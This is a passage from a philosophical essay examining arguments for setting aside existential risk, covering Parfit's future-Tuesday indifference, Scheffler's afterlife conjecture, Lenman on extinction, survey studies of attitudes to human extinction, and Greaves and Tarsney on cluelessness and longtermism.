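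Both the problem and the reply apply to later generations as well as to one's own later self. Jaeger says in a note that his argument keeps its force even if a change of values turns someone into a different person, and Greif's argument depends on how far two sets of values overlap, not on whose they are. Even if a future society of slave owners were as coherent as Caligula, people today could still have strong reasons of their own to support laws and institutions that make such a society less likely. Decisions about existential risk depend on reasons like these, because people alive now must make them.

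Most people have a special concern for their own future that they don't have for strangers. An argument that treats the two cases alike doesn't give people that concern for strangers.

### Pain on Tuesdays

Derek Parfit invented a man who cares about his pleasures and pains as everyone does, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, also discusses the more familiar failing of caring less about one's own future merely because it is further off. He says that even most people who think morality may require them to sacrifice their own interests would agree that we should not do this.

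On Street's theory, if the man's values are coherent and he has his facts right, he has no reason to care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she can't agree that he must be irrational. She argues in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) that he looks crazy mainly because people don't imagine him in enough detail. The philosopher Richard Chappell sets out her defence and replies to it in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

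Street describes two versions of the man. In one, his preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday morning he is horrified to find that he has booked an agonising operation for that day. His earlier self has arranged for his Tuesday self to suffer, and his Tuesday self tries to cancel the appointment. This is almost like one person mistreating another, so the example is hard to judge as a simple case of irrationality.

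In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, has preferences that never change, and he doesn't mind the pain even on Tuesdays. He is rather like a Buddhist monk who can detach himself from the heat of burning coals. This makes him seem less irrational, because he isn't suffering on Tuesdays the way we would.

Chappell thinks this changes the example. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. So his preference may depend on how the pain feels rather than on the day of the week. To separate the two, Chappell offers him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, with his mind altered if necessary so that he believes it is Wednesday and can't detach himself from the pain. If Indy picks Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday suffering after all, and if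 he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

This is a good reply to the claim that Indy looks reasonable, but it doesn't show that a man who picks Tuesday is incoherent. Street could accept that he is very strange but makes no mistake. What one thinks of her theory will probably depend on how credible one finds that.

She would have to say the same of a coherent person who is indifferent to posterity. This is in one respect easier to believe than the Tuesday case, because that person will never have to feel the pain. But it is also worse, because people born in 300 years can't stop the company from burying its drums, whereas the Tuesday self can at least try to cancel the operation.

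Chappell's test is useful here as well. Suppose a director of the company says she doesn't care about people who will live in 300 years. She may just care less about harms that might never happen, or about strangers in general. To check, we can tell her that the drums will certainly leak, and ask whether she would mind poisoning equally remote strangers who are alive today. If she would, and if certainty about the leak makes her mind about the later victims too, the date was not the reason for her indifference. If she minds about the living strangers but still doesn't mind about the later ones, her indifference does depend on the date, and it starts to look much like indifference to Tuesdays.

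A Kantian would say that someone who gives no weight to future people is making a mistake, even if all her preferences are consistent. Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must value the capacity for rational choice wherever it occurs. On this argument, she can no more exclude people because they will be born later than because they are not her.

The Kantian philosopher Onora O'Neill reaches a similar conclusion without Korsgaard's argument about the conditions of valuing. She starts from the fact that people are finite, vulnerable to one another, and have to reason together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she holds that a group of agents can't coherently adopt principles that would destroy or undermine the agency of any of its members. A principle of poisoning the people who come after us fails this test if those people are members of the group. It is not clear that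 they are, since they are vulnerable to us but we are hardly vulnerable to them. She could answer that what matters is whether they could accept the principle as a piece of reasoning, not whether they could harm us in return.

Street has since looked for something less contingent than a person's existing values. In work from 2016 that draws on Buddhism, she suggests that every agent faces the problem of attachment and loss, and that the best solution may be to identify with a point of view that transcends any particular, finite one. From that point of view, it would presumably not matter when a person is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia finds a tension between this impersonal standpoint and the first-person perspective from which people live. If Street's suggestion works, though, even someone indifferent to posterity has a problem that caring about others would solve.

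### Good for someone

Korsgaard's claim that everything good is good for someone also seems to favour the argument for setting existential risk aside. On her view, things can be important only to creatures for whom things can go well or badly, and nothing has value independently of all such creatures. The "someone" need not be human. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), her book on what people owe to other animals, she argues that a life can go well or badly for an animal too.

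Being good for someone differs from being valued by someone. Elliot values the complex life that might survive after all consciousness has gone, but that life would not be good for anyone in Korsgaard's sense. She claims that a universe without conscious creatures contains nothing good or bad. If so, when the last man fells the trees after every animal has died, he makes nothing worse for anyone except perhaps himself.

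Korsgaard's claim also makes it harder to justify adding up benefits and harms across people. Suppose that taking something from Jill would benefit Jack more than it would harm her. Many people would say that the result is better overall. Korsgaard thinks that it is better for Jack and worse for Jill, and doubts that there is any further fact about what is better overall, because there is nobody for whom the total is good. Bostrom's sum is a total of this kind, so if she is right, a hundred million expected lives don't combine into one enormous good that outweighs everything else. This is a serious challenge to his arithmetic, but accepting it makes it harder to explain why rescuers should save five strangers instead of one.

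The claim does not exclude later people, because it isn't limited to a particular time. The leaking drums are a simple case. The company's decision to bury the drums there will have been bad for each person who falls ill from the water in 300 years. Whether extinction would be bad for anyone is a separate and harder question.

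## Whether only present experience matters

One step in the argument for setting existential risk aside is the claim that what never affects people's experience cannot matter to them, and so gives them no reason to act. On this view, the poisoned water gives the directors who bury the drums no reason to act, because they will be long dead before anyone drinks it.

### Epicurus and the betrayed friend

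The idea goes back to Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BCE and wanted to cure people of the fear of death. In a letter to his pupil Menoeceus, he argued that everything good or bad for us lies in sensation, and that death is the end of sensation. Since we never exist at the same time as our death, he concluded that it is nothing to us. The Roman poet Lucretius later argued that the centuries after our death will be just like those before our birth, which nobody minds having missed.

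Epicurus asked whether death is bad for the person who dies. Someone could accept his argument and still work to protect people in the year 3000. To use it to set aside existential risk, I would have to add that something gives me a reason to act only if it affects my own experience. This claim is much stronger and would also excuse me from helping a stranger I will never hear of again.

The claim is doubtful even within a single life. Suppose a woman's closest friends despise her and mock her whenever she leaves the room, but hide it so well that she dies without finding out. (Thomas Nagel used a similar example against Epicurus in 1970.) Her life felt exactly like that of a woman with devoted friends, yet hardly anyone would be content to have it. According to a post on the BMJ blogs, events we can't experience can harm us if we have interests in them while we exist. The betrayed woman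 meets this condition because she wants her friends to be sincere. People who care now what happens after their deaths seem to meet it too.

Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do these things, not just feel as if we were doing them. An experientialist can reply that people refuse because they are used to the life they have, or because they don't trust the machine.

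That may explain some refusals. But suppose a father must choose between his sick child's recovery, which he will never hear about, and a perfect illusion of it while the child stays ill. Most fathers would choose the real recovery. An experientialist can explain this by counting the child's experiences as well as the father's, but someone who thinks only the father's own experience can matter to him has to call the choice a mistake.

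Many philosophers answer Epicurus with the deprivation account. Cholbi (2015) explains in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality* that, on this account, death at a particular time is bad for a person to the extent that their life as a whole would have gone better had they lived longer, even though being dead is not a bad state to be in. If a woman dies at 40 and would otherwise have had forty more good years, her death is bad for her because she loses them. If she had only months of agony ahead, it might not be bad for her at all. An experientialist can accept this account, since the lost years may be good only because of the experiences in them, but it implies that something can be bad for a person who never feels it.

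So a catastrophe that killed people in middle age would be bad for them, however suddenly it came. The deprivation account does not yet explain what would be bad about an extinction in which nobody died early.

### The asteroid and the empty nurseries

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) imagines that you know you will live out a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. (By "afterlife" he means other people living on after we die, not our own survival.) He thought that most people would be dismayed, and that few would be indifferent because they wouldn't be there to experience it. Their dismay would be an experience, but it would be about the asteroid, and if the asteroid didn't matter to them, they would have nothing to be dismayed about.

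Much of this dismay would be horror at the violent deaths of people we love. To set that aside, Scheffler borrows the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can still expect a normal lifespan, but people sink into apathy, and the British government opens "national porn shops" because its citizens are losing interest even in sex. Scheffler's argument doesn't depend on all of James's details. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to take part in them and care less about them.

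Scheffler's clearest example is cancer research. A cure may be generations away, and most of its benefits would come later still. Researchers carry on cheerfully even though they know they will probably die before any of this happens. But if nobody were going to be alive to benefit, many of them would probably stop. Scheffler concludes that, in this respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival does. He allows that people in an infertile world would still want relief from severe pain, and that friendship would probably still matter to them.

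If the conjecture is right, even someone who cares only about enjoying the present has a stake in humanity's future, because so much present enjoyment depends on assuming that there will be one. But a false belief would support that enjoyment just as well. Scheffler imagines a drug that makes people in the infertile world wrongly believe that humanity will survive. The drug would restore their enthusiasm. He thinks people offered it would still not consider it as good as a real future for humanity, because they would want their work to be worth doing as well as to feel that it was.

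Scheffler also quotes Protagoras's saying that man is the measure of all things. He finds it defiant because, he says, to value something is to take a stake in what happens to it later, and so to refuse to let the passage of time determine what is important. On this reading, someone who thinks humans are the measure of value has no special reason to care only about the present.

Scheffler's evidence doesn't extend to the very distant future. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, the nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the universe were going to end soon after his death. But people seem to need humanity to last only for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after they die, not for ever, and Scheffler suspects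 that we don't know how to think about billions of years. If reasons come from attachments like these, people have a strong reason to prevent extinction this century, but a much weaker one to care whether humanity lasts for a million years or a billion. Nearly all the lives in Bostrom's sum fall in that remote period.

### How much depends on posterity

Several philosophers think Scheffler exaggerates. Susan Wolf, replying to his lectures, argued that people who learned there would be no more generations could still find value in their present existence, and that this would motivate them to live worthwhile lives.

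Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, had already argued against Ernest Partridge's claim that life without posterity would be empty and pointless. Trisel replies that people can achieve most of their goals within a lifetime, such as graduating, marrying, travelling and having a career. He adds that a nurse caring for a patient is unlikely to worry about leaving a trace that lasts for thousands of years. Extinction would defeat William Faulkner's hope that a writer's work would still move people a thousand years later, but Trisel thinks that hope is unrealistic anyway. He compares the wish to leave an everlasting trace with trying to run a marathon in five minutes.

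This is persuasive about nursing and marriage but less so about cancer research, because a cure may well be within human powers, and in the infertile world the researchers would fail only because nobody was left to cure.

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, finds a mistake in the comparison between strangers and ourselves. Imagine crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Having both kinds is worth 110, only one kind 100, and neither 0, because you die. If you lose the apples and then the oranges, the first loss is 10 and the second is 100. That doesn't make oranges ten times as valuable as apples, since losing them in the other order would give the opposite result.

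Scheffler's argument has the same structure. We already know that everyone now alive will die, and we don't treat this as a catastrophe. In the infertile world there will be no later people either, and that does seem catastrophic. But this loss comes on top of the one we already expect, so our reaction to it can't show whether we value later people more than those now alive. Hiller suggests asking instead whether people would give up all future generations if everyone now alive could live on indefinitely. He thinks there are reasons to expect they would. He also points out that part of the breakdown in James's novel has a selfish cause, with people hoarding goods because nobody younger will look after them in old age.

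Scheffler offers a more direct test. He would rather die sooner and have humanity survive than live longer as the only human on earth. But the second option would also leave him alone, so his choice doesn't show how much he cares about posterity for its own sake.

I think Hiller is right that we care more about ourselves than about later strangers. But the argument for setting existential risk aside needs the much stronger claim that what happens after our deaths does not matter to us at all. The oranges are still worth having, which counts against that claim.

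### Love, interest and the other reasons

In a later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler set out four kinds of reason for caring about the future. These attachment-based reasons come from what people already love or value, and he offers them as an alternative to a general duty to promote everyone's welfare.

Reasons of interest come from the dependence Scheffler had described in the lectures, where he argued that many activities are worth less if humanity is about to end. Reasons of love come from caring about humanity itself, much as we are distressed at the thought of a loved one's destruction. Reasons of valuation come from valuing particular things that would disappear along with human beings, such as beautiful singing, close friendship and hilarious jokes. Finally, Scheffler finds a kind of reciprocity between generations, since later people depend on us for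 their existence and living conditions, and we depend on them for some of the value of what we do now.

A utilitarian may object to the reasons of interest. If they are simply self-interested, it seems grotesque to weigh them alongside the lives of trillions of people, as if extinction were bad mainly because it made our own activities less satisfying. Scheffler rejects this reading, saying that we have an interest in the survival of later generations partly because they matter to us. But then the reasons of interest seem to add little to the reasons of love and valuation, since the interest depends on the love and the valuing.

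Scheffler's reasons face a different objection, which is that they seem to describe our concern for future generations rather than justify it. Someone who asks why they should worry about future generations, and is told that people love humanity, may fairly ask why they should love humanity. A realist will want a further fact, such as that later people's lives are good whether or not anyone now cares about them.

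A Humean constructivist can more easily accept Scheffler's answer, because on that view there is no deeper fact to look for. But Scheffler's list gives no reason to someone who does not love humanity and has no projects that depend on it.

### Lenman on becoming extinct

The constructivist James Lenman holds the published position closest to the argument for setting existential risk aside. In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argues that, since human beings will become extinct one day whatever anyone does, it makes no difference from an impersonal point of view whether this happens sooner or later. He doesn't think that humanity needs to last a certain length of time, or that it has some transcendent purpose to fulfil first.

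If Lenman is right, Bostrom's calculation has no basis. Bostrom treats a later extinction as better than an earlier one because more people would live before it, and Lenman rejects this kind of impersonal comparison.

The inevitability of extinction isn't enough on its own to support the argument. Each of us will certainly die too, and on the deprivation account it still matters a great deal when we die. Lenman could answer that a woman who dies at 40 loses years she could have enjoyed, whereas humanity isn't a person who could have enjoyed the extra years. The argument then depends on whether later lives are good in a way that counts even if nobody misses them.

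Lenman also thinks that each generation has good reasons of its own to want extinction to come later, which he calls "generation-centred reasons" (quoted by Scheffler). People want successors who will think about them and their work, and many want children in order to leave behind something they value. Lenman thinks this wish can be a central and virtuous part of an ethical life. It can also become pathological, as when people are determined to have children however badly they expect the children's lives to go. Other considerations can therefore defeat the reason to want successors. It would be wrong to bring large numbers of people into the world knowing that they would suffer, though not always wrong to expose them to the ordinary risks of human life.

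Lenman agrees that no impersonal imperative requires people to postpone extinction. But he can't accept the argument's further claim that what nobody now feels gives nobody a reason to act, since what our successors will think about us gives us a reason even though we won't be there to notice. Nor could he accept that people may put the matter off as though it did not concern them, because every generation, including the present one, has this reason during its own lifetime. An extinction that threatens within decades threatens the successors whom people now alive want to have.

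His reasons probably don't extend very far into the future. Someone who wants their work to be remembered has a strong interest in the next few generations, and perhaps some interest in the next few centuries, but hardly any in the year one million. His reasons also concern extinction specifically. A permanent tyranny might leave people plenty of successors, and Lenman's argument that it doesn't matter, impersonally, when extinction happens gives no reason to let such a tyranny begin.

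Others have gone further than Lenman. Trisel accepts his impersonal argument and also doubts that the wish for a lasting trace deserves much weight. The blog essay *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter* contends that individuals care about their children and their countries but have no interest in the survival of the species as such. But it concedes that the things people do care about would end if humans died out. A parent who does not care about the species therefore still has a very good reason to prevent its extinction in the next fifty years.

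The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested a reason that is less personal than Lenman's but doesn't involve adding up lives. He thought an early extinction would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business unfinished, an idea that *Unfinished Business* develops. If so, the date of extinction matters after all, at least until the business is done.

### Other people's experiences

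Cholbi mainly criticizes Scheffler, who takes our dismay at extinction as evidence that we value things other than experiences. Cholbi replies that this dismay shows only that we value things other than our *own* experiences. The last generation would watch their projects fail and their friends die. They might die slowly and painfully, or live for years knowing that everything was about to end. Someone who believes that only experiences are good or bad can be horrified by all this, just as they are by what prisoners suffered in the Nazi death camps.

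This is a strong reply to anyone who concludes from experientialism that we can ignore the future, but it doesn't by itself show that extinction should come later. There will be a last generation eventually, and if extinction is bad because of what those people go through, postponing it may only shift the suffering to a later generation. It might even seem best for humanity to end soon, if it could end gently. To prefer a longer future, an experientialist has to count the good experiences that people would have in the meantime.

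Cholbi describes an outlook that does this. It treats time as only a medium in which value can exist, and a good experience counts for as much in one century as in another. He notes that his criticism of Scheffler also applies to Lenman, since it offers an impersonal reason to think extinction bad. Lenman could still deny that adding more happy people makes the world better. That disagreement is about whether possible lives count, and the claim that only experiences matter doesn't settle it.

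### Ninety-nine per cent and everyone

Scheffler relied on guesses about how people would react, and psychologists have since asked them. They took their main question from Parfit, who in 1984 compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost anybody would rank these from best to worst in that order, but Parfit asked whether the difference between the first two or the last two is greater. If we count deaths, the first difference is greater. Parfit thought the second was greater, because the whole human future is lost only if everyone dies. He expected most people to disagree.

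Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this prediction. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered 99 per cent to 80 per cent to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted those who chose the difference between 80 and 100 per cent as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

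Different participants saw different versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. A fourth described a very long future without war, crime or depression, which humanity would enjoy unless it became extinct. The samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The last two samples saw only the plain version and the one with the very good future. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes as expected.

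| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

As Parfit predicted, most people thought, without prompting, that the deaths of the first 80 per cent made the bigger difference. But 78 per cent of the 183 Americans in a separate survey called extinction bad, so this result doesn't mean that people were indifferent to it.

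The description of a very good future more than tripled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad. If people cared only about present experience, information about the distant future should have made no difference to them. Some participants may have taken the description, or the reminder, as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. But this is unlikely to explain the whole change, and Schubert and colleagues found the same pattern in all three samples of people with no special commitment to the cause.

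The sterility version closely resembles Scheffler's infertile world, but it gives him only limited support. More than half of the British participants, and about seven in ten Americans, still thought that the first 80 per cent made the greater difference. The American result was close enough to the result for the plain version that chance could explain the gap. Sterilising billions of people would cause great grief, so someone can give this answer and still be appalled by the end of humanity.

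Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, have since asked more direct questions. In two American surveys and one Chinese survey, 66 to 70 per cent of people said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, 21 to 27 per cent said it would be neither good nor bad, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good. Americans' most strongly endorsed reasons for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die, of which only the last is about what anyone would feel during the catastrophe.

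But when 251 Americans ranked eight issues for society, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In the earlier American survey, the median participant put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 per cent, but said it would have to be 30 per cent for prevention to be the top priority. Coleman and colleagues then gave another group ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value, the kind of reasoning behind Bostrom's calculation. The training did not change how participants ranked extinction against other issues.

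### What a survey can tell a constructivist

These results need not trouble a realist. If the survival of humanity is valuable independently of anyone's opinion, a survey can't change that, just as a survey about the age of the earth can't change the earth's age. A realist might still use the results to work out how to persuade people, or how far to trust their intuitions.

They matter more to a Humean constructivist, who thinks that people's reasons depend on what they value. If about two thirds of people think that extinction would be bad, then many of them probably have some reason to help prevent it, even if they have never done so. And if they still care more about healthcare after learning how to do Bostrom's arithmetic, a Humean can't simply explain this as a failure to multiply.

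But a survey answer is only a first judgement, and it may fail Street's test. Half of the British participants who read a few sentences about the long term found extinction uniquely bad, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who didn't. Perhaps the sentences reminded them of something they already cared about. Schubert and colleagues also found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This fits that explanation, although such people may differ from others in many other ways.

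An average answer doesn't show what any one person has reason to do, either. Some of the people who called extinction neither good nor bad may have meant it, and may have nothing else in their lives that conflicts with that answer. Others presumably have children or work in cancer laboratories, and a Humean would say they have more reason to care about extinction than their answer suggests.

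## What follows if distant outcomes cannot be known

James Lenman's "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), published two years before his article on extinction, gives a famous example of how little people know about the effects of their actions. A bandit in ancient Germany raids a village and kills everyone he finds except a pregnant woman, whom he spares on a whim. Sparing her seems decent. But suppose she is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If the bandit had killed her, Hitler would never have been born, and millions of his victims might have lived out their lives.

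Lenman argued against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) breaks his argument into steps. Many acts, both important and trivial, affect who is born, and these acts have huge effects that nobody can trace. The effects people can foresee are "a drop in the ocean", so if consequentialism is true, people can hardly ever tell whether they are acting rightly. The Holocaust also changed who was born later, so a consequentialist can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly. But people can tell that he did, so the argument's conclusion is that consequentialism is false.

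To conclude from Lenman's example that we may set existential risk aside, one has to add the premise that outcomes nobody can know give us no reason to act. One then has to explain why the bandit still had a reason to spare the woman, since Lenman did not conclude that he might as well have killed her.

### Effects that cancel out

The philosopher Hilary Greaves uses a gentler example in *Cluelessness*. On the way home, you stop to help an old lady across the road. Stopping changes the timing of both your journeys and delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough for a different sperm to reach the egg. Everything that child does is then partly an effect of your stopping.

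The number of people whose identities depend on your act probably grows with each generation, whereas the philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that remote effects fade like ripples on a pond. The good and bad effects won't cancel out either. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will on average be about 80 units away from zero, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. So you can't be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping an old lady will do more good than harm.

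Greaves thinks this is harmless, because the unknown effects cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which leaving her at the kerb does. The two stories deserve equal probability, so helping her has the higher expected value because it benefits her. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness.

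Lenman had rejected this reasoning because it relies on a principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when there is no more reason to believe one than another. The principle leads to contradictions if applied everywhere. Suppose you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf and that its cover has a single colour. The chance of red is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much smaller if they are "red", "blue", "green" and so on.

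Greaves replies that this rules out only an unrestricted principle of indifference. Doctors who interpret medical trials also need some assumption about what to believe before the evidence comes in, and nobody rejects medicine for that reason. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, agrees that practical reasoning needs the principle but doubts that anyone can defend it independently. This seems enough to justify helping the old lady and sparing the bandit's captive.

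Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that we can't know some outcomes because there is no fact to know. He thinks, for example, that there is no true answer to which sperm would have fertilised which egg if you had gone to the pub instead. Similarly, suppose a psychopath considers connecting a doomsday device that will go off if a fair coin lands heads. It isn't true that billions of people would die if he connected it, only that they might. Connecting it would still plainly be wrong, so a moral theory has to take account of what might happen and how likely it is. People have to think about existential risk in the same way, since most of the harm is only possible.

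### Reasons that cannot be weighed

Some cases, which Greaves calls cases of complex cluelessness, lack this symmetry. In them, there are reasons to think that one act will tend to have much better long-run effects than another and reasons to think the opposite, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other.

Her main example is donating money for bednets, which protect children from malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths the nets prevent, but not the later effects of more children surviving, including the effect on population size. Some people argue that the world already has too many people, and others that it has too few. The effects of a larger population could therefore be good or bad, and they might outweigh the benefit to the children themselves. The arguments on the two sides are quite different and don't come in matching pairs, so it would be a mistake to assume they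 cancel out.

Does this kind of ignorance give people permission to do as they like? One way to represent it is to let a person hold a whole set of probability estimates, some of which favour one act and some the other. Greaves compares three rules for acting on such a set:

- On a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative does better on every estimate in the set. People may then work on existential risk or ignore it.
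- On a restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative does better on any of the estimates. People may then do neither.
- On a third rule, it is indeterminate whether either act is permissible.

Only the liberal rule supports someone who wants to set existential risk aside. Greaves thinks the rule fails to explain why such choices feel so uncomfortable, since it makes them like choosing between two equally good bales of hay. But she also points out that decisions about which job to take, whether to have children and whether to give up caffeine have the same structure. Most people manage to make these decisions, so the discomfort may be a poor guide.

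### What exactly nobody knows

People who call the distant future unknowable may mean different things. The most obvious is that nobody knows what life will be like in 10,000 years, including what people will believe or worry about. But a mother doesn't know what her baby will be doing at 40, and she still has a reason to stop it crawling into the road.

Bostrom's argument would be damaged more if we did not know whether humanity's survival would be good on balance. A long future could contain more misery than happiness, for instance under a permanent tyranny. His arithmetic counts every additional life as a gain, so it gives no reason to protect humanity's future to someone who has no idea whether the good would outweigh the bad.

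People may also not know whether a particular act reduces the risk. Research on dangerous viruses could lead to a vaccine, but it could also let a virus escape from the laboratory. This ignorance is about means. A patient who doesn't know which of two drugs works still has a reason to get well, and also has a reason to find out which one does.

Anyone arguing for setting existential risk aside therefore has to show that nobody can tell whether survival would be good, or that nobody can tell whether any available act would make it more likely. It is much easier to show that we don't know what the future will be like, but that isn't enough. Even if we knew nothing about the value of the distant future, existential risk would still endanger people alive today.

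### Extinction lasts

Longtermists often reply that extinction is an exception to the general rule that long-run effects are unpredictable. If humanity dies out, it will very probably stay extinct, and we can predict this while knowing very little else about the distant future. The effects of helping the old lady are harder to predict because they can develop in many different ways.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney built a model to test how far this reply holds. A foundation can spend $1 million on public health in poor countries, gaining about 10,000 years of healthy life, or on reducing existential risk, for example by supporting research on pandemics. For the second option, he counts only benefits that come more than a thousand years from now.

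Suppose the grant works, and humanity survives the next thousand years when it would otherwise have died out. Something may still wipe out the difference later. Another catastrophe could destroy civilisation anyway, or, in the world without the grant, a new intelligent species could have evolved and taken humanity's place. After either event, it no longer matters whether the grant worked. If such events happen at an average rate of r a year, the probability that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt). For a humanity that never leaves the solar system, the formula is:

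Expected benefit = p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

Here p is the amount by which the grant raises the chance of surviving the first thousand years, v is the value of civilisation per year, and T is when the sun may make the earth uninhabitable, 500 million years later. The integral equals (1 − e^(−rT))/r. Unless r is extremely small, this is almost exactly 1/r, the expected number of years the difference lasts.

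Suppose that r is one in 10,000, so that the expected duration is 10,000 years. Tarsney sets v at 6 billion years of healthy life per year, close to what he thinks people enjoy now. His figure for p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one chance in 50 trillion. He reaches it by assuming that if humanity did nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point, and then working out what share of all that labour $1 million would buy. The result is:

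2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ × 10⁴ = 1.2 years of healthy life

The health programme provides 10,000, so it wins easily.

In his other model, humanity starts to settle other stars a thousand years from now, moving outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of the time, so he adds a term for them:

Expected benefit = p × ∫ (v + w × N(t)) × e^(−rt) dt

N(t) is the number of stars people have reached by year t, and w is the value of civilisation around each star per year, based on 300 million people per star. T is now 100 trillion years, when the last stars should burn out. The table gives his results as multiples of the benefit from the health programme, so any figure above 1 favours reducing existential risk.

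| Yearly rate r | Expected duration (1/r) | Humanity stays in the solar system | Humanity settles the stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

If humanity settles the stars, reducing existential risk is the better option when r is below about 0.000135 a year, which means that the difference lasts about 7,400 years on average. If humanity stays in the solar system, r has to be below about 0.000000012, which is very demanding. But Tarsney chose most of his figures to be unfavourable to longtermism. If the grant adds a one in 10 billion chance of survival, and civilisation in the solar system becomes a hundred times as valuable as it is now, r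 only has to be below 0.006, which means that the difference has to last only about 170 years on average.

He also keeps r constant, although many longtermists expect the danger to fall once humanity gets through a "time of perils". David Thorstad disputes that hypothesis.

Nobody knows the true value of r, and this uncertainty helps the longtermist. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that humanity settles the stars and, if it does, one chance in a thousand that r is as low as one in a million. Multiplying the table's 47 million by both chances still leaves about 47 times the health programme's benefit. Tarsney is uneasy about this result because nearly all the expected benefit might depend on a combination of events with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. He concludes that the case for longtermism survives his test if people are willing to act on such tiny probabilities of enormous gains,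 and is less secure otherwise.

His model addresses the worry that the effects of present acts will fade, but not the other kinds of ignorance, because he assumes that survival is good and that the grant makes it more likely. If research on pandemics is as likely to cause one as to prevent one, p is zero. If it is more likely to cause one, p is negative, and a low value of r only makes the harm last longer.

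### Outcomes nobody has thought of

In the bednet example, people at least know what the competing considerations are. Joe Roussos, Anthony DiGiovanni and others have argued that the most important effects of an act may be ones nobody has thought of. This is called unawareness.

Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend longtermism, give an example of how hard it is to foresee what will matter in the distant future. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force. Hardly anyone at the time could have seen that bringing about modern science sooner might be much better. People today could easily be in the same position. A donor considering solar geoengineering (cooling the earth by reflecting sunlight back into space) can list its possible effects on harvests and on relations between countries, but may miss the effect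 that matters most in the long run.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that people always reason with simplified models, and that a decision can be rational at the time even if a better model would have led to a different one. They also suggest adding "something I haven't thought of" to the list of possibilities and giving it a probability and a value.

It is hard to see what value to give an action's unknown distant effects. Zero would be right if the good and bad effects balanced, but there are reasons to expect an imbalance. Past technologies have often done harm that nobody foresaw, which suggests a negative value. On the other hand, people may think of objections to acting more easily than objections to doing nothing, in which case the effects they have missed are more likely to be good. Similar past decisions can't show which value is right, because nobody has a record of their effects a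 million years later.

I think a better reply is that people who can't foresee what will matter should try to keep humanity's options open. Suppose the long-run future is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, while extinction is worth 0. If nobody can ever influence which future comes about, survival has an expected value of 0, the same as extinction. But if later people will find out which future they are heading for and can turn the bad one into something worth 0, survival has an expected value of 50.

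This reply works only if later people learn enough and use what they learn well, and a critic can say that nobody knows whether they will. They might settle other planets and bring factory farming with them. So the reply only reduces the problem, and someone who wants to do the most good over all of time should probably be much less confident than Bostrom's calculation suggests.

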